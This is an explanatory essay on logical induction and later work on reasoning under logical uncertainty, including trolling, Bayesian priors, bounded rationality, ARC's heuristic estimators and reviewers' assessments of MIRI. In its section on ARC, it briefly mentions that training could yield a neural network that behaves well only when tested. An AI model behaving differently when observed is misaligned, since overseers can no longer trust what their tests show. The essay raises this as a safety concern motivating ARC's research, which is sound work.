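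A more general theorem covers relations between sentences. If exactly three sentences in each of a series of groups of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three, the seven prices in each group will eventually add up to about 3. Other versions concern whether computer programs halt, which Alan Turing proved that no method can always decide. If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the probability assigned to the nth one halting approaches 1 as n grows. If the listed programs all run forever but nobody can prove it, the probability assigned to the nth one halting within f(n) steps approaches 0, for any computable function f.

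Some lists mix true and false sentences in no recognisable order. Suppose that the axioms settle every sentence in the list, and that a fraction p of the sentences are true in the long run. Suppose also that no efficient rule for selecting sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, can find an infinite selection with a different long-run frequency. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. The standard example is a probability of about 10% that a distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader has time on day n to calculate the nth digit, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit in position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function. The theorem gives 10% only if these digits are unpredictable, which is an assumption.

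The proof uses a trader like the one that sold overpriced claims about digits of pi, except that it buys when the price is too low, say 6 cents or less. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share's worth of undecided sentences. Checking whether the proofs have settled a sentence may be slow, so on day n the trader gives the check only n steps and counts the sentence as undecided if the check hasn't finished. This delays some purchases, but every check finishes eventually, so the trader never stops buying permanently. Because an efficient rule selects its purchases, one in ten of them must pay off.

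Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Among the claims in a list that an inductor gives a probability of about 80%, if the fraction that are true settles down, it settles at about 80%. If it never settles, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to about 80%. The fraction can fail to settle when claims come in growing clusters that each depend on a single unpredictable digit, like the growing batches of coin outcomes that EvOp was built to handle, and good forecasts can then look badly calibrated most of the time.

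A reasoner can also easily fake calibration by assigning 80% probability to claims it is sure of, to make up for errors elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result, that no efficient rule can pick out claims on which the prices are persistently too high or too low, provided that the proportion of true claims among them converges. This condition is unnecessary if a fast program can determine whether each selected claim is true before the next one comes up.

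An inductor's prices also become accurate about themselves. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between two bounds, and not too close to either, the price of the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) lies between these bounds" approaches 1. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies clearly outside the bounds, that price approaches 0. For example, when today's price of φₙ is 70 cents, a share in "today's price of φₙ is between 60 and 80 cents" will eventually cost almost $1. The margin around the bounds can shrink to zero over time, but the theorem needs it because some sentences refer to their own prices, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the prices of these sentences approach 80 cents, and the fraction of them that are true keeps returning to 80%.

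The last group of theorems concerns future prices. Write Eₙ for an expected value calculated from the prices on day n, and let f(n) be some later day that is not too hard to calculate. Then the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n)) approaches zero. An inductor therefore can't go on giving claims a probability of 30% while expecting to give them 60% later. A stronger theorem, called self-trust, is roughly

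P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For example, an inductor may now assign a low probability to a conjecture. But conditional on its later assigning the conjecture more than 95%, it already assigns about 95% or more. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "> p" with a gradual one, because self-referential sentences would otherwise be counterexamples. If φ is "the later probability of φ is below 50%", then φ is certainly false given that its later probability is 50% or more.

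### How this compares with the 2014 agenda

A logical inductor meets the goal described under "Impossible Possibilities" in the 2014 agenda, because its prices converge to a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. Each day it computes a better approximation of that distribution.

A logical inductor also does much of what Soares and Fallenstein asked for under "Logical Priors". Unlike a Solomonoff reasoner, it can take the axioms of Peano arithmetic as given. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that P∞ gives a positive probability to all the axioms in a list being true together, if the list is consistent and a program can write it out, even if it is infinite. One can therefore start an inductor with no axioms about numbers, condition it on Peano arithmetic, and get a logical inductor for arithmetic. The early conditional probabilities may be nonsense. If "φ and ψ" is priced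 at 12 cents on day 17 and ψ at 1 cent, dividing the first price by the second gives φ a conditional probability of 1,200%, so the definition caps the result at 100%.

Logical inductors do not meet Hutter, Ng and colleagues' requirement that a reasoner become certain of a true universal statement as it sees more and more instances. Sawin and Demski's impossibility result implies that no computable method can meet this requirement while also converging to coherent probabilities and avoiding certainty about claims that have no proof or disproof. For example, for any computable function f, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns a probability that approaches 1, as n grows, to the claim that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) symbols or fewer. But the probability it assigns to there being no contradiction at all stays below 1, even in the limit, because the axioms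 cannot prove their own consistency.

The result therefore nearly meets the agenda's goals on these two problems, if good behaviour in the limit is enough. It helps less with a system that rewrites itself, the example Soares and Fallenstein used to explain why the problem mattered. The self-trust theorem covers later prices from the same inductor, not the behaviour of a redesigned successor.

### Any number of bad days

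None of these theorems guarantees anything about a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after every price on its 23rd day is set to 0. The same would be true if every price on its first 10^100 days were set to 0.

The argument is easiest to follow for the paper's own algorithm, which gives only finitely many sentences a price above 0 each day. If a trader exploited the altered market, someone could write the altered prices into its program so that it placed the same orders in the original market. The prices it paid would differ on only finitely many days, so its total gains would differ by at most a fixed amount. It would therefore exploit the original market too, which is impossible because the original is a logical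 inductor.

Any finite record of probabilities, however absurd, could therefore be the start of a logical inductor, so nobody can tell whether a system meets the criterion by watching its probabilities, however long they watch.

The algorithm does limit its errors, but far too loosely to be useful. Its combined trader can gain at most $1, and the weighted losses of the individual copies total at most $2, so no copy can gain more than $3 divided by its weight. Suppose the patient trader is tenth on the list and the market prices every φₙ at 50 cents. The copies with budgets of $2 or more all trade alike and have a combined weight of 1/2,048, so each can gain at most $6,144. The trader doubles its money each time the day number grows tenfold, so the market must stop making this error by day 10^13. If the trader is thousandth on the list, the same argument allows the error to continue past day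 10^1000. The prices may improve much sooner, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

That calculation also relies on knowing when the proofs will arrive. Without that knowledge, there is no general way to calculate when a logical inductor will become confident of a theorem. Suppose that a program could take any sentence and any threshold below 1 and calculate a deadline, after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were provable. The following procedure would then decide whether any sentence φ is provable:

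1. Search for a proof of φ, and at the same time watch for a day when its price is at or below a threshold whose deadline has passed.
2. If φ is provable, the search for a proof eventually succeeds.
3. If φ is not provable, its limiting price is below 1, so it eventually misses a deadline for some threshold.

But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines for any logical inductor over arithmetic. The argument doesn't apply to claims that a known, finite computation would settle, such as a claim about a particular digit of pi, because a program can decide whether those are provable. It therefore doesn't rule out a theory with better guarantees about such claims.

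### The problems that the paper lists as open

One of the four open problems Garrabrant and colleagues name is how to direct the reasoning. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture has no way to focus a logical inductor on it, or to stop the inductor once the probabilities are good enough for a decision. The algorithm assigns probabilities but does not choose actions, including which question to work on first. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program might consult a partly trained inductor to find out which facts bear on a question, but they call this idea purely speculative.

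The theorems also leave open how to reason about what would follow if a false claim were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Once the theorem was proved, any conclusion followed from supposing it false, because a contradiction implies everything. Until a proof appears, a logical inductor has to allow that the theorem might be false, and Garrabrant and colleagues think the inductor's conditional probabilities are probably reasonable, but they have not proved this. Calculating those probabilities involves dividing by the probability that the theorem is false, which goes to zero.

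This problem matters for decisions because an agent weighing its options has to consider actions that its program will not output. Soares had thought that a good theory of such counterfactuals required a theory of logical uncertainty, but logical induction did not provide a good theory of counterfactuals.

The third problem concerns old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and when Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy, they counted this strongly in its favour. Their judgment is hard to account for in standard probability theory, since an ideal reasoner would have considered every theory already and used the evidence as soon as it arrived. Logical inductors do get better at finding patterns in old data, but they do this by trying every efficient program in turn, so we learn little from them about how to invent a good theory.

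The fourth is efficiency. Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the algorithm's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational prices. Elsewhere they call it "abysmal". By a rough calculation, even 100 sentences can be priced to the nearest cent in about 10^200 ways and have up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of truth values to check.

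The running time also affects what it means for an inductor to be right "early". The theorems measure time in days, and calculating a single day's prices may take longer than running the program they are about. An inductor saves time only on claims that take even longer to prove, such as those about the Ackermann digits of pi.

In 2022 Alex Flint published an explanation of logical induction for software engineers, with code. This can make the steps easier to follow, but a faithful implementation still has to do the exhaustive search. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested a more practical experiment in 2016. It would use a narrow subject and a fixed set of very fast traders, and it would find nearly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. They wrote that only a test could show whether such a system would learn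 to respect logical patterns.

### Is impracticality a fair objection?

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend anyone to run their algorithm. They say the right comparison is with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which no computer can run, rather than with belief propagation, an efficient method for approximate probabilistic reasoning. In *New paper*, MIRI's post announcing the result, Soares wrote that Solomonoff's theory had nevertheless led to ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models and work well in practice. He hoped logical induction would lead to similar methods for logical uncertainty.

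These would differ from existing ensembles, in which each member makes its own predictions. A trader can instead correct one inconsistency in the combined prices, such as a difference between the prices of φ and "not not φ", without predicting whether φ is true. MIRI also suggested a use in learning what people want. If a person makes a losing chess move, an AI system that models people as perfect reasoners may conclude that she wanted to lose. A model of a reasoner who hasn't worked out all the consequences of her beliefs would allow for a mistake.

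The history of ensemble methods gives this defence only limited support. Garrabrant and colleagues make a weaker claim than Soares did. They say that Solomonoff's basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. That would be true even if practitioners had arrived at the approach independently, so it doesn't show that Solomonoff's ideal helped them find it.

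Still, "Logical Induction" presents its theory as an ideal, so slowness alone is not a fair objection. The lack of guarantees at finite times is a better one. Solomonoff's forecaster is uncomputable, but the bound on its total loss holds for every finite amount of data. The logical induction criterion gives no such bound, since any finite record of prices is compatible with it.

This matters because Soares and Fallenstein wanted an ideal that designers could compare practical systems with, just as they could compare chess programs with Shannon's ideal. Showing that a system has behaved like a logical inductor so far would give designers no reason to trust it, because the same is true of every possible system. They would need to compare the system with a particular algorithm, or with a stricter criterion that sets deadlines.

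## Later theory on reasoning about unfinished computations

Theorists kept working on logical uncertainty after 2016, so they did not regard the problem as closed. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) called logical induction "the gold standard for logical uncertainty" while presenting a different method. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) said it would be progress to add upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and useful estimates of how much computation a task will need.

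Most of the later work addressed questions other than how to make the algorithm faster. Abram Demski and others asked whether a reasoner could learn from proofs by ordinary Bayesian updating, and how it should make decisions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, looked for a way to estimate the result of a computation without relying on a track record of estimating similar ones.

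### Trolling a mathematician

A Bayesian who learns that a sentence is true gives it probability 1, drops the cases where it is false, and scales up the rest in proportion. A logical inductor instead sets prices by balancing its traders' orders, so no simple formula connects today's prices with yesterday's.

Demski argued that an agent deciding in advance how to respond to a possible proof should plan to update on it by Bayes' rule, because an agent that responded in any other way would want to rewrite itself. But in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), he showed that someone who chooses which proofs to show a Bayesian reasoner can push its probability for many unsettled sentences up or down as far as they like, without telling it anything false.

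The simplest version of the argument is mainly Scott Garrabrant's. Suppose that a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities, that they respect "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem has probability zero. Suppose also that the reasoner gives some sentence x a probability of 50%. The "troll" then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely on the assumption that x is true.
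2. Because t is a theorem, "x implies t" is one too. The troll shows the reasoner a proof of "x implies t".
3. This rules out only the case where x is true and t is false, which held at least half of x's probability. So x is left with at most 25%, while "not x" keeps its 50%. After rescaling, the probability of x is at most 1/3.

Each round at least halves the odds on x, so ten rounds bring its probability below 0.1%. The troll pushes the probability back up by doing the same to "not x".

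The troll can always find a suitable t. If the reasoner gave every theorem more than 50% assuming x is true, it would give every refutable sentence less than 50%. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by looking up these probabilities, and logicians have proved that no program can do that. Demski compares the effect to becoming less confident of the axiom of choice after learning of a strange consequence, the Banach–Tarski paradox.

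A reasoner can be trolled without a real opponent. Demski worried mainly that it might mislead itself through the order in which it searches for proofs. The problem also affects sentences that someone will later prove or refute, so the reasoner could be almost certain of a claim shortly before seeing its refutation.

The reasoner might defend itself by allowing for how its informant selects proofs, just as someone shown only red balls from a pit might suspect that whoever is showing the balls is choosing only red ones. Demski had not found a good way to model this. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), he sketched an argument that trolling is fairly easy, which blocked some ways around the problem.

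A logical inductor's probabilities converge whatever order the proofs arrive in, so nobody can keep them swinging forever. But an inductor achieves this by giving up Bayes' rule. The trolling result therefore left open whether any reasoner could follow Bayes' rule and still be sure to converge.

### A prior that resists trolling

In January 2018 Demski reported in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that Sam Eisenstat had found one. His method gives each sentence φ a fixed, nonzero chance μ(φ) of being drawn. It then draws sentences one after another, discarding any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A sentence's probability is its chance of appearing somewhere in the resulting sequence.

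Demski had already proposed a prior of this kind. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which proofs arrive. If the fifth proof the reasoner sees is of "x implies t", the reasoner updates on this being the fifth sentence drawn, as well as on the sentence being true.

This stops the troll because every new draw still comes from the same distribution, apart from the discarded sentences. Suppose μ gives x and "not x" a 1% chance each. Until the proofs settle x, each still has at least a 1% chance of being drawn next, however many implications the troll has proved, so the probability of x stays between 1% and 99%. This guarantee holds at every step, whereas a logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the limit.

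The probability of x also converges, instead of swinging between 1% and 99% for ever. Some finite set of sentences is large enough that a draw from μ falls outside it only 0.05% of the time. Since each draw has a 1% chance of being x, there is about a 95% chance that the draws will settle x before any sentence from outside the set appears. The sentences in the set have only finitely many logical relations, so eventually proofs will have revealed all of these that they ever will. After that, new proofs can move the probability of x by only about five percentage points, and a larger set makes this bound arbitrarily small. The final probability depends only on which sentences the reasoner sees proved, not on their order.

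The prior has serious limits. Since the values of μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a value of 1% or more. As a reader of the illustrated version objected, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across any given range short of the full range from 0 to 1. The reasoner also never learns that someone is selecting the proofs, so after a thousand one-sided proofs it still expects the next sentence to come from μ. Nothing in the method makes it learn, as a logical inductor does, that about a tenth of pi's distant digits are 7s.

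*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* appeared nine days later. It called the result a fundamental advance and set out to extend it by sampling programs that print whole lists of sentences. Demski himself later described Eisenstat's prior as "pretty dumb" and argued that any other prior that avoided trolling would be similarly crude.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

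In a talk in June 2020 and an essay that August, Demski argued that logical induction gives people a reason to stop treating Bayes' rule as the only rational way to change their minds. He explained this using the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had reached a similar view, called radical probabilism, without thinking about computation. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey believed that a change of belief can be justified even if it doesn't come from learning something with certainty. He accepted Bayes' rule when an observation makes some claim certain and leaves the reasoner's conditional beliefs unchanged.

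A standard example is a cloth seen in dim light, which looks red but might not be. A Bayesian can answer that the observer is at least certain of how the cloth looked. Demski found this kind of example unconvincing for the design of artificial agents and thought unfinished computations made a much better case. A reasoner may apply a rule of thumb to a large number and conclude that the number is very probably prime, changing its mind by thinking rather than by observing anything new.

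The usual defence of Bayes' rule is a Dutch book argument, in which a bookmaker can take money from anyone who plans to update differently. Demski points out that the bookmaker needs to know in advance how the person will update. The argument therefore applies only to reasoners who can predict how they will update, and nobody can predict the result of a long computation without running it.

This does not make every change of mind rational. Demski keeps the constraints that logical inductors meet in the limit, such as convergence and calibration, and points out that Bayes' rule does not guarantee them. Suppose a Bayesian thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of heads, but the coin is fair. Whenever she has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, she gives each hypothesis 50%, and the next flip moves one to 67% and the other to 33%. The counts will be equal infinitely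 often, so her beliefs never settle, and a trader could exploit them.

She could reply that she should have considered a fair coin. Demski then suggests a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times, and so on. She could add that possibility too. Demski admits he does not know who would ultimately win this exchange.

Demski had hoped for new practical tools for reasoning with probabilities, but wrote in 2020 that he still had none to offer. He also clarified that an inductor comes to trust the later prices its own method would produce, but not the future output of the computer running it, which a fault could corrupt. Two inductors also need not trust each other about sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved. This further limits how useful the self-trust theorem is for a system that rewrites itself.

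### From beliefs to choices

Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that the obvious way to make decisions with logical induction, having an agent take whichever action has the highest expected value according to an inductor, fails because it runs into the unsolved problem of counterfactuals. Making the agent occasionally act at random would avoid this problem, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer did not think rationality should require it (*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, 2023).

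They dropped the probabilities and applied a test directly to choices. In each round, an agent picks one of several options, estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option each round and states a reward, which they call its promise. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
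- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by an ever-growing total.

Suppose that in every round the agent can either take 60 cents or bet on a new distant binary digit of pi. The bet pays $1 if the digit is 1. One hypothesis always recommends taking the 60 cents and promises exactly that amount. No test will count against it, so the agent can estimate its reward at less than 60 cents in only finitely many rounds. By the first condition, the agent must then earn at least 60 cents a round on average. If it cannot predict the digits, the bet earns only 50 cents on average, so it must take the 60 cents almost every time.

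Now suppose the sure payment is 40 cents. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 49 cents earns about 50 cents per test, so the agent eventually has to match that promise, which it can do only by betting. Under standard decision theory, the agent should just calculate the digit.

The agent can also handle choices that depend on its own program. Suppose it can take 50 cents, or choose a box that contains $1 if its program takes the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and could not choose optimally, because the box would contain $1 if it took the 50 cents and nothing if it chose the box. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 50 cents, because the box is empty whenever the agent chooses it.

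To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does, and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Every hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so the agent never stops giving it chances, but the total allowance paid out per round shrinks to zero.

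The auction takes far less computation than the exhaustive search in logical induction. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only that much time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Apart from trivial cases, no agent that meets the criterion can run within the limit itself. The low overhead makes it harder to argue that theories of this kind must be too slow to use.

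But the guarantees still hold only in the limit, and the agent may bet badly on the digits of pi for any finite number of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how an agent should best use ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent also lacks much of what made logical induction attractive. They leave open whether a stricter version of their criterion would make the agent's estimates respect logical relations, and whether their theory can help anyone build better systems.

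They also proved that two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. But the criterion does not ensure cooperation, because it allows almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves.

### Estimating without a track record

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ARC researchers Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) sought a theory of a different kind of mathematical guess. They began with arguments that mathematicians already use. When mathematicians know the chances of two events but nothing about how the events are related, they multiply the chances to estimate the chance that both happen, and revise the estimate if someone notices a connection.

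Take the chance that a random number x near 10^100 and the number x + 2 are both prime. Each is prime with a probability of about 1/230. Treating these events as independent gives 1/230², or about 1 in 53,000. There are some connections to correct for, however:

- If x is prime, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too. This doubles its chance of being prime.
- If x is prime, it is not a multiple of 3, so x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, and not a third of the time as a random number would be. This multiplies the chance by 3/4.
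- Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes are smaller. Together, all the corrections raise the first estimate by about 32%, to about 1 in 40,000.

No proof rules out a further large correction. For x and x + 1, the first estimate would also have been 1 in 53,000, but the right answer is zero because one of the two numbers is even.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They called this a *heuristic estimator*. Its guesses should add up correctly and be consistent with proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not change them. They knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. The best one they could design for logic circuits sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

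The simple method easily goes wrong on circuits. In one example, two gates each output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of them does. Assuming independence gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually agree.

A problem like trolling also appears here. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. ARC therefore wanted estimators that would stay close to a well-supported answer no matter what arguments were added.

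A logical inductor learns how much weight to give different methods from how well their predictions turn out. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone pointed out the argument above, although it could eventually learn to give such arguments weight after they had succeeded. They thought that theories like logical induction might help set standards for judging a heuristic estimator but could not replace one.

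Heuristic estimation and logical induction share one principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the theorem that a logical inductor's prices approach its expectations of its later prices.

### Predicting what a neural network will do

ARC hoped to use these estimates to check AI systems too complicated to prove anything about. Testing a system on sample inputs is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a trillion cases. Researchers could in principle use an argument based on how the system works to estimate how likely the failure is before anyone has seen an example.

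*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by an ARC researcher, describes the plan. Researchers would watch a network during training, record the structure it acquires, and use this record to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe. They would then train the network to lower that estimate.

The plan depends on never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. She checks 1,000 of them and finds that 470 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 47% for the whole range. An estimator of ARC's kind starts from a reason to expect 50%, corrects for the 1,000 numbers checked, and keeps the 50% estimate for the rest, so its overall estimate is still almost exactly 50%.

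This is the opposite of how a logical inductor learns from past frequencies that one digit of pi in ten is a 7. The two differ because training might produce a network that behaves well only when someone is testing it, and the digits of pi carry no such risk of deception. For ARC's purpose, a reasoner that relied on that method would be unsafe even if it were fast.

ARC has made progress on networks with random weights. It conjectures that for any type of network there is an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics such as the mean and variance for each layer in turn.

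The post still relies on logical uncertainty, though it doesn't list it separately among the plan's requirements. It describes its probabilities as the best guesses of a smart gambler with limited computing power, such as a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even.

Trained networks are much harder, because training gives them structure that random networks lack. The researcher reports that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continuing to find none would be "a huge red flag".

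## How funders, reviewers and mathematicians judged the result

The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research was in 2016, just before MIRI published logical induction, so it is better evidence about the problem than about the solution. Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund MIRI's expansion, and MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, an unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, described software that lets a theorem prover reason about its own proofs.

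Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano (who later founded ARC), Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also took part as outside reviewers, but none of them saw logical induction, because MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI instead presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Both reviewed it, but Open Philanthropy published reviews of only the other three papers, so their opinions at the time are not public.

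Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. Reviewers admired the theorem-proving paper and disagreed about Kosoy's. They found the rest of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared the whole output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

Open Philanthropy's second conclusion, which it called particularly tentative, was that the research had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other work it could fund. The advisers generally did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

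Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000, and wrote that one could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million. Several of its reasons for giving the money had little to do with the theorems. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, expected the grant to bring more people into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for their time on the review. It also doubted its own judgment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

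MIRI expected a poor reception. Before the reviews began, Soares gave a 20% chance that outside reviewers would rate *Inductive Coherence* "good", and an 8% chance for *Asymptotic Convergence*. He considered the two papers a single result, interesting because their methods fitted together so badly, and gave a 70% chance that Christiano would see the pair as real progress. But Open Philanthropy had the papers reviewed separately.

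In the online exchange *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, MIRI also objected that Open Philanthropy's selection left out the one paper MIRI had written to appeal to academics. That paper was about how agents can learn to predict each other, so including it might have improved MIRI's reputation but would not have changed anyone's opinion of the work on logical uncertainty.

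### Objections that outlived the papers

Several of the reviewers' objections to *Inductive Coherence* also apply to logical induction. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer asked why the properties that the paper guaranteed were the right ones to want. There is a better answer for logical induction, because its properties all follow from a single criterion.

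The same reviewer raised the harder problem that someone who has to decide soon must use an early probability, and suspected that no program could work out how close that probability was to its final value. The suspicion is correct for logical inductors over arithmetic, for much the same reason that no program can calculate when an inductor will become confident of a theorem.

One adviser made a different objection, that the paper confused strength with safety. A system that fails to notice some kind of pattern can be safe if it is well calibrated and suitably unsure about what it can't prove. A system might also meet the paper's condition and still be certain of something false when it has to act, as long as more computing time would eventually correct the error.

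Soares replied that he was "completely on board" with not letting the perfect be the enemy of the good. He said that MIRI was using simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not aiming for perfect reasoning. His reply explains why MIRI did the work, but it doesn't answer the objection. Logical induction later partly met the objection, since a logical inductor is calibrated in the limit. But the inductor may still be certain of falsehoods for any finite number of days, so the adviser's second point still fully applies.

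The same adviser thought researchers should ask whether a particular system with a fixed amount of computing power behaves reasonably, rather than study limiting behaviour. The adviser's example of good research came from Q-learning, a method of training systems by reward that tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers noticed this bias, corrected it with a variant called double Q-learning, and found that the correction also improved performance.

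The adviser also expected that studying real systems would easily produce stronger results of the same kind as MIRI's, and gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If AlphaGo can win from one position, it should also rate as winning any position from which it can reach the first in one move. This resembles the rule that a sentence should be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The adviser was fairly certain that one could prove AlphaGo's ratings would become more consistent in this way as it grew larger and searched further.

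Soares agreed that research like the Q-learning work was worthwhile, but thought that machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

A reviewer of the theorem-proving paper, not of the papers on logical uncertainty, objected that future agents will rely on heuristics. Soares replied that heuristics won't work well if they approximate something unworkable. He was defending research on self-reference, where the obstacles Gödel found also affect systems that aren't built on logic. His reply is less convincing for logical uncertainty, because mathematicians guess well about unproved claims even though nobody knows what ideal method, if any, they are approximating.

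Another adviser who reviewed the same paper thought that people would probably have to train systems to reason well, and that the reliability of such systems would be "ultimately an empirical question". This prediction is more relevant to why the problem later disappeared from lists of alignment difficulties. Soares did not dispute that, by default, people were unlikely to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason, but he disagreed with the adviser about how dangerous that would be.

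The reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* were more technical. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof but suspected the proof could be repaired, and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications. The reviewer also asked why the paper left out the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that this method fails on the paper's example of fair coins. A second outside reviewer thought the paper added very little to what was already known, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

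### What mathematicians made of it

MIRI published logical induction in September 2016. Soares had predicted that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, or someone of similar standing, would probably be at least a little excited to see the two earlier papers together. Aaronson (2016) welcomed the combined result that October in a blog post, *Stuff That's Happened*. He noted that readers had repeatedly asked him how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, called the paper sophisticated, and hoped it would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, economists and others. But he gave it one paragraph in a list of news, said he could not do it justice there, and did not claim to have checked the proofs.

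Yuan's introduction for mathematicians gave the result more space and was enthusiastic. Yuan hoped that the theory might eventually clarify the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians use for and against hard conjectures, such as a recent argument that all the Fermat primes (primes of the form 2^(2^n) + 1) are already known. He called this hope very speculative. When a critic raised Yuan's ties to MIRI, Soares confirmed that Yuan had been an unpaid intern there in 2013 and had occasionally tutored its staff.

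In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield doubted that the theory captured how mathematicians come to believe things. He thought analogy mattered most and gave the Poincaré conjecture as an example. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no settled view of the conjecture until William Thurston proposed a broader one that included it. Evidence for other parts of the broader conjecture then persuaded them that the Poincaré conjecture was true, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on it.

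Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor does learn from one kind of analogy. Suppose an efficient program can write out two lists of hard sentences, one about each of two fields, and the sentences in matching positions are usually both true or both false. The inductor's prices for matching sentences will then approach each other, except where a difference between them makes the predictions more accurate. Another participant, Mike Shulman, found this interesting but was not sure that many real analogies fit the pattern. The analogy that persuaded the experts on the Poincaré conjecture, for instance, did not come as a long list of matched pairs. Yuan answered that how people use analogies is probably a question for cognitive science, and that the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

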